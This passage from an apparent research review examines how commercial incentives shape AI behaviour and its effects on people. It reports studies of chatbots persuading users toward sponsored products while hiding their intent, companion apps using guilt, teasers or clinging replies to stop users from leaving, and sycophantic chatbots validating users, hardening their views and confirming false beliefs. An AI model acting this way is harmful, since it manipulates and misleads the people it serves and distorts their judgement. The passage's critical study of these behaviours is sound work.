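| Placed them high in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

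Random choice would give 20%, so listing sponsored books first in the chat made little difference, while arguing for them made a large one. This is the best available evidence on why it matters that ChatGPT separates ads from its answers. An ad outside the answer lacks the chatbot's main advantage, the ability to fit its arguments to what the customer has just said.

Keeping the two apart would also cost a firm revenue. If it earned a $1 commission on each sponsored choice, every 100 shoppers would bring in about $27 with neutral listing and $61 with persuasion. Adding labels would reduce the $61 only to about $56. That difference was too small to distinguish from chance, though the data are compatible with a fall of around 12 percentage points in the rate of sponsored choices. A rule that requires only labels may therefore leave most of the incentive to persuade in place.

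It is less clear that the readers lost anything. When offered a dollar in exchange for their book, participants who had used a persuasive chatbot kept it about as often as the others. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and 1 point in the search group. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were on average as good as the rest. But real sponsors may pay most to promote products that would otherwise sell badly, or that cost more, as in the flight experiment.

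A notice that states the chatbot's aim may work better than a "Sponsored" label. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in Britain in July 2026, in which a chatbot tried to change people's views on issues rather than sell them something. Telling participants that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect. Readers choosing a free book may have disregarded the "Sponsored" label because the choice mattered little, or because they have seen the word on so many web pages. The European Union's AI Act now requires firms to tell people that they are talking to an AI, which is different from telling them what the AI is trying to achieve.

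### Companion apps at the moment of leaving

Companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support from an artificial character. Most earn money from subscriptions, paid extras or ads, so they gain when people stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what these apps do when a user says goodbye.

The researchers chose six popular apps and held 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the companion before sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people read each reply to the farewell and marked it as manipulative if, for example, it tried to make the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss or ignored the goodbye.

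| App | Manipulative replies | Showed ads |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | No |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The paper's headline rate of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app that sold no paid extras. Including Flourish lowers the rate to 31%. Only the apps' replies were real, although the abstract also calls the farewells "real".

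The contrast between Flourish and the other five apps fits the idea that revenue encourages manipulation, but the differences among those five fit it less well. Chai carried ads and, according to its own researchers, selected replies to keep users talking, yet it had the lowest rate of the five. The other two apps with ads had the highest rates, but two apps are weak evidence of a pattern.

The characters may explain some of the variation. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random. Many such characters come from romantic or dramatic role-play, where "grabs your arm" may be part of the story. If users favour possessive characters and the app displays popular ones more prominently, clinging replies could become common even if no one at the firm wrote or trained for them. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether training, instructions or something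 else produced the behaviour.

They then tested whether such replies keep people talking. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange with the same manipulative replies and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average further messages | Intention to quit |
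|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 70 |

A hint that there was more to say kept people in the chat for an average of 98 seconds, compared with 16 after a neutral reply. The paper's claim of up to 14 times more engagement is based on the number of messages, and the figure is so large partly because people who received a neutral reply sent almost none. Participants stayed because they were curious, not because they enjoyed the chat more. In a follow-up experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. Many who kept writing after the other replies did so out of politeness or to complain. Of 250 people who continued, about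 three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

Competition would discourage some of these tactics but not others. People said they would abandon an app that grabbed them or begged them to stay, so a firm that tracks whether users come back should learn that such replies are a mistake. The teaser, however, was the most effective tactic and carried no measurable penalty. OpenAI has cut back on similar teasers in ChatGPT, which suggests that they aren't limited to companion apps and that a firm can choose to curb them.

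The experiments measured minutes, so they don't show whether manipulation brings people back the next day. The tactic can also affect only users who say goodbye. Farewells appeared in 12% to 23% of conversations in the three sets De Freitas and colleagues examined. If farewells were similarly common across companion apps and 37% of them received manipulative replies, about 4% to 9% of conversations would include such a reply.

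### Feeds ranked by engagement

Feeds have the longest record of ranking for engagement. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared such a feed with what its users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm had selected and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

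The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the newest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets usually differ) overall and by 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Reading them left people with a slightly worse opinion of their political opponents.

Users wanted to see the tweets the algorithm chose only slightly more than the newest ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they wanted to see the political tweets it chose less (by 0.18). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. This is real-world evidence of the gap between use and benefit that Kleinberg and colleagues modelled, though the gap was small for tweets in general and clearer for political ones.

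Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisanship than the engagement feed, but much of the improvement came from showing readers fewer tweets by their political opponents and fewer attacks on their own group. Attacks on their opponents remained about as common. Asking people what they want doesn't automatically produce a healthier feed. Another version broke ties in a reader's ratings by ranking hostile tweets lower, which greatly reduced hostility without showing readers more of their own side.

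Each person's third feed drew on only about 20 tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had already chosen, so a platform choosing from millions of tweets might do better. The researchers randomised the order of the tweets but did not assign people to use one feed or another over time, so their results show what the algorithm selects and how people react to it at the time. Other researchers changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for up to three months in large experiments and found no significant effect on political polarisation.

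### AI video feeds

People wrote most of the posts that such algorithms ranked, but in September 2025 Meta and OpenAI introduced feeds made up entirely of AI-generated videos. Meta added Vibes, a stream of short videos, to its Meta AI app. OpenAI launched Sora, an app where users generated videos, often of themselves and their friends, and scrolled through other people's. OpenAI said it was not optimising the Sora feed for time spent and would ask users about their wellbeing.

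More than a million people downloaded Sora within five days, but the analytics firm Appfigures estimated that downloads fell by 45% in January 2026. In March, OpenAI announced that it would close the app. Meta continued with Vibes and began to test it as a separate app.

Sora's fate shows that early downloads may not reflect lasting demand. It doesn't prove that people dislike AI video, because generating video is expensive and OpenAI had other uses for its computers. A firm that pays to generate clips has to earn more from each viewer than one that only ranks videos people upload for free. This changes if creators pay to make the AI clips and the platform only shares its revenue with them.

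### Songs, books and pictures made for payment

Music services usually pay from a common pool in proportion to plays, which can make a huge catalogue profitable even if hardly anyone listens to a given song. If a play earns a third of a cent, a song with 90 plays a year earns 30 cents, but 10,000 such songs earn $3,000, and AI makes them cheap to produce. Since 2024 Spotify has paid nothing for tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays in the previous year, so these songs would earn nothing there. In September 2025 the company said it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in twelve months.

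The best figures on supply and audience come from Deezer, a French streaming service that uses software to detect fully AI-generated music. In November 2025 it reported that such tracks made up 34% of daily uploads, about 50,000 a day, but only around 0.5% of plays. Deezer also judged up to 70% of those plays to be fraudulent, generated by automated accounts to collect royalties. At 70%, genuine plays of AI-generated tracks would make up about 0.15% of all plays.

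Those numbers may understate AI music's popularity. The uploads are new, while plays are spread across all recorded music, and most new songs by people also find few listeners. It would be fairer to compare AI tracks with human tracks uploaded in the same month. Deezer also leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations, so its listeners rarely come across them by chance. Even so, a third of uploads is poor evidence that people want AI music, since much of that supply exists because uploading is cheap and uploaders can cheat the payment system.

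Amazon has seen a similar flood of new books, with a somewhat different result. The economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found that the number of new books appearing there roughly tripled after language models spread, and that their average quality, judged by how readers responded, fell. But some of the books below the very top of each category were better than their predecessors. If Amazon's search and rankings keep the worst books out of sight, the lower average does readers little harm, and a few more good books may leave them better off.

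AI-generated images found a large audience on Facebook. *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) examines more than 100 pages that had each posted at least 50 of these images. One image received 40 million views and was among Facebook's most viewed posts in the third quarter of 2023. Some pages sent followers to websites full of ads or tried to sell them products that didn't exist. Reporters at 404 Media also found people who made such images to earn the bonuses Meta paid for popular posts.

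These AI pictures got millions of views on Facebook, whose algorithm showed many of them to people who didn't follow the pages. AI songs got few plays on Deezer, which excluded them from its recommendations. We can't infer from the size of either audience how much people like the material. Many Facebook users also didn't realise that the pictures were artificial. To separate taste from promotion, a platform would have to recommend AI-made and human-made work equally often to random groups of users and see what they chose to follow, replay or buy.

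### Laws as a test of incentives

If companion apps manipulate users because firms pursue engagement, a law that penalizes manipulation should reduce it. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires firms to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, firms must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. An earlier version of the bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and other techniques that encourage heavier use, but legislators removed that part before the bill passed. The final law addresses some of the harms of long use but still lets firms encourage it, at least among adults.

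China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 addressed the behaviour in the farewell audit much more directly. It required providers of emotional companionship to offer an easy way to exit and not to obstruct users who wanted to leave. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

De Freitas and colleagues published their rates before either law took effect, so repeating the audit would directly test both. If revenue drives the behaviour, manipulative farewells should fall most in apps subject to a ban on obstructing exit, and much less where the law requires only reminders. A fall of the same size everywhere would suggest another cause, such as newer models or bad publicity.

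Firms also respond to the threat of lawsuits. In November 2025, after families had sued the company and before California's law came into force, Character.ai stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. It gave up some of its most engaged users. Adults kept their access, and the ban does not show how the characters now respond when an adult tries to leave.

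## Experiments on how people respond to AI output

Researchers randomly assign people to different kinds of AI output and compare what they think, write or choose afterwards. These experiments can show how a product changes the people who use it, which download and revenue figures don't measure. Many also record which output people prefer, and therefore which model behaviours a firm would reinforce by training on their approval.

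### Advice that takes the user's side

People often ask chatbots about quarrels and give only their own side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members judge who was at fault in a dispute. They chose only posts where the forum had found the poster to be in the wrong, yet the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

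They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a similar quarrel and read a reply that either approved of that person's behaviour or criticised it. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight exchanges with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to approve or criticise. On seven-point scales, the group that received approval differed from the group that received criticism as follows:

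| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, varying the reply's supposed author | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they had already made up their minds about what had happened. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism from the AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

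The experiments had no neutral condition, partly because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. The figures therefore show how the effects of approval and criticism differed, not how much either changed the view people would have held without a chatbot. For the live chats, the researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts and nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants who grew more confident may have been right.

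Participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to return to it. They trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI instead of a person, but it influenced their judgement just as much. Labelling advice as AI-written may therefore do little to protect people from flattery. A warmer tone also made no difference to participants' judgement of the quarrel, which suggests that a chatbot can sound friendly without having the effects of one that takes the user's side.

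### Political conversations

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found a similar preference when people talked about politics. Their three experiments had 3,285 participants. In the first, described by Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, 1,083 people had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version told to validate their views, some with a version told to challenge them, and some with a version given neither instruction. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The later experiments added newer models and the topics of abortion, immigration and healthcare.

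The validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and their certainty 4.04 points higher, according to Iyer's *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (2025). The challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without instructions had no significant effect, although Rathje and colleagues had expected it to make people more extreme. These changes are small, but each followed a single brief conversation.

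Validation also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits like intelligence and empathy. They saw the chatbot that agreed with them as unbiased and the one that challenged them as highly biased, so asking users whether a chatbot is fair is a poor way to detect flattery.

In the third experiment, some chatbots supplied facts and others only agreed or disagreed. One-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme, while people's enjoyment came from being validated. A chatbot that sympathised with its users but gave them facts from both sides might therefore keep much of its appeal without hardening their opinions, though the experiment did not test one.

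How much people like an agreeable chatbot depends on what they compare it with. Participants in Cheng's and Rathje's studies compared agreement with criticism or challenge. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants compared a more sycophantic chatbot with a standard one that already tended to side with the user, and found the more sycophantic one less useful. All three results make sense if people dislike contradiction more than they enjoy flattery. In that case, training a model on their ratings would teach it to avoid disagreement even if users didn't want lavish praise.

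### Confidence without discovery

Agreement from an AI can also mislead people who don't care about praise. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains this with Bayes' rule and a puzzle about number sequences.

Suppose someone is trying to guess which rule a set of sequences follows. She suspects a narrow rule that allows 10 sequences, but the true rule may be a broader one that allows those 10 and 30 others. If she sees examples drawn at random from the sequences the true rule allows, any sequence that fits her guess is four times as likely under the narrow rule (1 in 10) as under the broad one (1 in 40). If she starts with even odds, three such examples in a row raise the odds for her guess to 64 to 1.

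That reasoning is sound only if the examples are random. A chatbot that picks examples to match her guess will give her three that fit whether or not the guess is right, so she becomes almost certain without having learned anything.

In the experiment, 557 people tried to discover a rule with a chatbot's help. An ordinary chatbot hindered discovery and inflated confidence about as much as one told to be sycophantic. People who saw randomly drawn examples found the rule about five times as often. Ordinary chatbots may therefore have little effect on people's views about gun control, where most have already heard both sides, but a much larger effect on their views about a new idea they have not yet tested.

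### How users rate real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an observational study by Anthropic researchers, used AI to analyse about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for exchanges in which Claude could weaken a user's own judgement, for instance by confirming a conspiracy theory, declaring the user's partner manipulative or writing a message for the user to send unchanged in a personal dispute.

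Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude could distort the user's beliefs about reality, occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. But users rated conversations that could weaken their judgement more highly than others, which agrees with Cheng and colleagues' results.

Users gave lower ratings than usual when they appeared to have acted on Claude's output by adopting its value judgements or sending its messages, and some said they regretted it. Users who had apparently acted on false beliefs still gave high ratings, presumably because they had not found out that the beliefs were false.

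Users were not randomly assigned to these conversations, and only some leave ratings. Conversations about emotional subjects, for example, might both involve more dependence and get more thumbs-up ratings. Still, the difference in ratings before and after people acted suggests that firms could cheaply improve the preference signal by asking users to rate advice again a few weeks later, when they know how it turned out. The later ratings would reflect the harm from a message that ended a friendship, but not from a false belief that the user still holds.

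### Biases that pass between people and AI

An AI system can also pass on a bias that it learned from other people. Glickman and Sharot (2025) followed this process in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, a series of experiments with 1,401 people. One had three stages:

1. People briefly saw groups of 12 faces and judged whether more of them looked happy or sad. They answered "sad" about 53% of the time, although the two answers were correct equally often.
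2. An algorithm trained on their answers chose "sad" about 65% of the time.
3. New participants judged the faces, saw the algorithm's answer and could then change their own. The share of "sad" among their own judgements rose from about 50% to 56%.

The algorithm exaggerated the bias because it had to predict noisy answers. If it can't distinguish between certain faces, and people call them sad 53% of the time, its best prediction is "sad" for all of them. Preference training can turn a preference held by a modest majority into near-unanimous output in much the same way.

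People's bias grew more when they interacted with AI than with other people, and they often underestimated the AI's influence. But an accurate algorithm made their judgements more accurate.

In another of their experiments, participants viewed pictures of financial managers, mostly white men, made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. Afterward, they picked a white man as the most likely financial manager about 38% of the time, up from 32% before. This is closer to a cultural effect, because the pictures changed what people thought a financial manager looks like.

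Writing assistants can change opinions too. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that suggested text arguing for one side. They were about twice as likely to argue for that side as people who wrote without help. In a survey straight afterwards, their opinions also leaned towards that side, and most had not noticed that the assistant was biased.

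Wei and colleagues cite experiments of this kind to justify including preference drift in their model. The experiments support it indirectly, because they measure changes in people's opinions of social media rather than in which kind of AI output they like.

Jakesch and colleagues measured opinions immediately after the task, and Cheng and colleagues report no later follow-up. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides better evidence on duration. People who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. A short conversation can therefore have a lasting effect, at least when it gives people specific evidence, but nobody has shown that the effect of brief, unearned approval lasts as long.

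### When people can see what is popular

A change in one person becomes cultural only if others adopt it. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) studied how people choose what to copy when they can see others' choices. Feeds that display likes give people similar information, though the experiment involved no AI-made pictures.

The 1,008 participants worked on black-and-white drawings of 16 by 16 pixels. At each turn, a participant saw the 12 latest drawings in a "market", picked one, changed up to 24 pixels and added the result to the market. They aimed to make something that later participants would pick. The researchers ran 128 separate markets for 60 rounds each, and in half of them showed how often people had picked each drawing.

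Where participants could see these counts, the drawings became more alike in their pixels, subjects and ancestry. The markets also moved away from their starting images more slowly. Success became more unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.69 compared with 0.61. A coefficient of 0 means that every drawing gets the same number of picks, and a value near 1 means that a few drawings get almost all of them.

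Participants still cared about the drawings themselves. Gautheron and colleagues estimate that choices based on popularity mostly replaced random ones, which help keep unusual drawings in circulation.

People also made more cautious changes when they could see what was popular. Their odds of turning a drawing into something fundamentally different were 16% lower, and their odds of extending an existing pattern were 18% higher. The researchers could not rule out that some of this happened because people started from different drawings.

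For the first 48 rounds, independent raters found the drawings in markets with popularity counts less beautiful and less creative than those in markets without them. In the last 12 rounds the gap shrank and may have reversed, although the apparent reversal could easily be due to chance. Gautheron and colleagues suggest that small changes help protect good work. If a drawing has 100 features, each either right or wrong, changing one at random improves the drawing half the time when 50 are right, but only one time in ten when 90 are right. Bold changes therefore help early and do damage later, and popularity counts may slow a culture's progress at first but preserve what it has achieved.

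### Whether machine discoveries survive

Selection can also spread an improvement that people would hardly ever find alone. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues tested this with 1,155 people and a ten-move game in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025).

A player who avoided losses could earn up to 200 points a move, or 2,000 in total. A player who first accepted three losses of 50 points reached moves worth 400 each, and could earn

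3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650 points.

The researchers set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the groups, three of the first eight players were machines that had discovered the better strategy through trial and error. From the second generation on, each person saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from and watched that player's moves. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones.

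In the groups without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 groups with machines, people learned it from the machines. Nine of these groups kept it until the last generation, and six lost it. By the last generation, every player in these groups had learned from a machine through one or more other people. Between 30% and 50% of the people in each later generation of these groups could also describe the strategy in words, so they had not merely copied moves.

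Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery survives only if it is hard for people to make, easy enough for them to learn and visibly better than what they already do. They adjusted the game to meet these conditions after earlier trials in which people found the simple strategies by themselves and could not pass on the very complex ones. The result in nine of 15 groups is therefore evidence that such discoveries can survive, but not an estimate of how often they do. In the researchers' simulation, the machines' contribution disappeared when people learned from a random player instead of the best one they could see.

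Players in this game could trust the scores, because a higher score meant a better strategy. Chatbot users often lack such a measure. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people gave higher ratings to the advice that made them less willing to repair a relationship. If people choose what to copy by how good it feels or looks, copying can preserve bad habits as well as the winning strategies it preserved in the game.

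### Rewards for originality

Writers in experiments on AI and variety often have no reason to stand out. Jo and Raghavan (2026) gave some writers a reason in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*. They asked 200 people to write a short story and another 400 to write a pitch for a digital camera. Half of the writers in each task could use a chatbot as they liked. Separately, half could win a bonus for originality, while the others could earn one for technical quality.

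In 19 of 28 comparisons, final texts by people with access to the chatbot were significantly more alike than texts by people without it. The chatbot's first drafts were much more alike than those final texts, and many of its stories began with "I woke up". People restored much, but not all, of the variety by editing the drafts and making further requests.

The reward for originality made camera pitches written with AI more varied on six of seven measures, but still less varied than pitches by people working alone. It had no significant effect on the stories, perhaps because there were only 50 writers in each group.

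Writers who sought originality kept less of the chatbot's text. In their typical camera pitch, 67% of the wording came from the chatbot, compared with 87% for writers rewarded for quality. In the story task, they spent up to 50% more time writing prompts without a matching gain in variety, so their own editing probably helped more than the prompting. Writers with more AI experience tended to keep more of the chatbot's text, so there is little reason to expect practice alone to make people's work more distinctive.

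These results fit Castro and colleagues' model, in which people accept a default when changing it isn't worth the effort. A bonus for originality makes the effort worthwhile. But only the most original writers could win that bonus, while anyone who met the standard could earn the other, so competition may have contributed to the effect. The more original texts also scored somewhat lower for technical quality.

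People can also preserve variety by contributing at the right stage. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) divided story writing into planning, drafting and two rounds of review and revision, and assigned each step to a different person or AI agent. They collected 427 stories with the help of 333 people. Raters found stories written entirely by AI more creative than those written entirely by people, but the AI stories were more alike.

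When a person planned the story and AI did the rest, the stories were more varied than all-AI stories and just as creative. Human revision also increased variety but lowered creativity, while human drafting or reviewing increased variety much less. Each condition had fewer than 30 story chains, so the ranking of the roles needs confirmation. If it holds, a firm could preserve some variety by asking users for their own idea before offering a draft.

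### When AI exposure raises variety

Some experiments found that contact with AI made people's ideas more diverse. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) asked more than 800 people to think of unusual uses for everyday objects. Before answering, participants saw examples from earlier participants, in some cases mixed with examples from ChatGPT. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, the group's ideas became more varied, but individual ideas were no more creative. With fewer ChatGPT examples, variety did not increase.

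Shiiku and colleagues (2025) had people and AI agents select and rewrite one another's stories. AI-only groups produced the most varied stories at first, but mixed groups' stories later became more varied.

These findings are consistent with the evidence that AI assistance makes writing more alike, because the studies made different comparisons. Jo and Raghavan compared people who had a chatbot with people who relied on their own ideas. Ashkinaze and colleagues largely replaced examples from other people with examples from AI, and the human examples may have been quite alike. AI can increase variety when it introduces ideas a group lacks, but it can reduce variety when everyone uses the same suggestions instead of their own.

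### From one session to several years

Jo and Raghavan's story experiment took each participant about 25 minutes. Brinkmann and colleagues' players typically finished in under 14 minutes, so five generations of players had little more than an hour of experience in total. Most of these experiments show that AI output can change people, and in which direction, but the size of a change after years of use depends on how much of it lasts.

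Suppose that someone talks to a validating chatbot once a week and each conversation makes their attitude 2.7 points more extreme, close to what Rathje and colleagues found. If none of the change fades, the total shift reaches 54 points after 20 weeks. If half of the accumulated shift fades between conversations, the total never exceeds 5.4 points, and if nine-tenths fades, it never exceeds 3. An experiment that measures people only once, straight after the first conversation, can't distinguish between these cases.

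The effect of each conversation may also change with experience, if people learn to discount flattery or come to trust the chatbot more. Friends and colleagues who disagree with them might undo some of its influence, unless they consult the same chatbot. Researchers can't learn much about the effects of experience or of other people from participants recruited online, who mostly work alone for a small payment.

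A better experiment would assign people to different chatbots for several months, test their opinions, tastes and writing without AI, and repeat the tests some weeks later. It could measure preference drift directly by asking people at each stage to choose between their chatbot's style and others. It would still underestimate any influence that spreads between people, because the comparison group would also be reading emails, articles and posts written with AI.

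## Measured changes in language and creative work

Experiments on people rarely last longer than an hour, but archives of abstracts, podcasts and computer code cover the years before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Researchers can use these archives to see whether language and creative work changed as chatbots spread. Explaining a change is harder. A chatbot may overuse a word because raters favoured it, because it was common in the original training text, or because of some other step in training. The word can then spread because many people use the chatbot, even if no reader likes it.

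The best-documented change is the spread of words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve". Researchers have studied how such words pass from training into scientific abstracts and everyday speech, though the studies don't all examine the same words.

### Why chatbots say "delve"

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward tested whether human feedback causes language models to overuse certain words. Their earlier paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), listed several possible causes, including human feedback, the training text and the choice of algorithm.

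Researchers began by comparing the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, with the Instruct version, which had also had preference training. Both versions wrote continuations for the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the Instruct model's. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Of the 814 words that the Instruct model used significantly more than the base model, 813 were also more common in its text than in the real second halves. The Instruct model also favoured 28 of the 32 "AI words", such as "delve", that other researchers had already identified.

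The base model had learned from the original training text too, so that text can't explain most of the overuse by itself. Juzek and Ward consider human feedback the most plausible cause of the difference, but the Instruct model had also trained on example answers, tool use and safety, and their comparison can't separate these effects.

Evidence from other models makes supervised fine-tuning on example answers a serious alternative explanation. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compares the one-word answers of 105 models to 96 prompts. The study includes OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. Fine-tuning raised the share of OLMo's answers matching the 105 models' most common answer from 23% to 54%, and later preference training and reinforcement learning changed it little. Part of the increase came from the model learning to answer questions at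 all. The test also measures agreement between models, not overuse of a word in an essay.

*Not X, but When* (2026) counts a Mandarin construction that chatbots overuse. It appeared 0.94 times per 10,000 characters in human text and 2.4 to 8.7 times in text from models available through commercial services. In 12 small open models, some of them with preference training, the rate ranged from zero to 1.4 and was below the human rate in ten. Preference training therefore doesn't always lead to overuse. Commercial developers may use different data or train more heavily on ratings.

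Juzek and Ward also tested raters' preferences directly. They had Llama Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, then picked 30 pairs of similar length in which one version contained many of the suspect words and the other few. They recruited 400 people, mostly in African countries, because technology firms often hire raters in poorer countries where English is widely used. In the 4,039 ratings that remained after the researchers excluded careless participants, raters chose the version with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time.

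That is weak evidence for the human-feedback explanation. The main test treats all the ratings as independent, although each person contributed as many as 20. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between abstracts, but it tests the preference against 0% when the relevant baseline is 50%. Its estimates put the preference only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%. If people had no preference, a gap at least that large would occur about 13% of the time.

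The preference is also too small to explain the overuse by itself. A 52.4% share means odds of 1.1 to 1. Under the formula for preference training, this would make texts with many of these words about 1.5 times as common relative to the others at β = 0.25, and about 2.6 times as common at β = 0.1. "Nuanced" became more than 80 times as common, even though raters chose versions containing it only 46.6% of the time. Annotators' taste for familiar text doesn't easily explain the overuse either, since the base model rarely used these words.

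The researchers left "delve" and 20 other well-known AI words out of the rating test because people had already started to dislike them. They also didn't train a model on the ratings. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that raters caused ChatGPT to use "delve" so often, and OpenAI hasn't published the data that could show whether they did.

### Scientific abstracts

The rise of these words in publications is much clearer. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, analysed 15.1 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict how many abstracts would contain it in 2024. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as predicted, "underscores" in 13.8 times as many and "showcasing" in 10.7 times as many.

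The kinds of words that became more common suggest that chatbots caused the change. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the words that suddenly became common were nearly all related to the papers' subject matter, such as "remdesivir". In 2024, nearly all were style words, and two-thirds of those were verbs. A new research topic wouldn't explain why scientists in hundreds of fields started to write "showcasing" in the same year.

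Kobak and colleagues also used the words to estimate how many abstracts had been edited with a chatbot. If the share of abstracts containing "potential" is 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted, AI must have edited at least 5.2% of abstracts, assuming nobody began to use the word more on their own. By combining many words, they estimated a minimum of 13.5% for 2024.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, improved the estimate. Some papers would have contained a given word anyway, so the gap between the observed and predicted shares understates AI use. If q is the observed share and p the share expected without AI, then

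share of papers with AI help ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p).

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%. That gives a minimum estimate of AI use of (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 25%. The researchers then searched for the set of words that gave the highest reliable minimum, and their resulting estimates were 68% for abstracts and 89% for full papers. In passages of equal length, they found signs of AI in 68% of Discussion sections but only 32% of Methods sections, so authors seem to rely on it most for argument and interpretation.

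The 89% figure depends heavily on the prediction of what people would have written without AI. Suppose 98.9% of papers contain at least one word from the set. If 90% would have contained one without AI, the formula gives 89%. If people's own habits had changed so that 95% would have, it gives 78%. These numbers are invented, but the real observed shares are also close to 100%, where small errors in the prediction matter most. The estimate agrees reasonably well with a 2025 survey in which more than 70% of respondents said they used AI to help them write.

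Chatbots have affected every large group of scientists, so researchers have to compare today's writing with a forecast of what it would have been like without chatbots. That forecast becomes less reliable each year as people copy AI's style or deliberately avoid it. Software for identifying individual AI-written texts doesn't solve the problem, because it makes many mistakes and disproportionately flags work by non-native English speakers.

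### Unscripted speech

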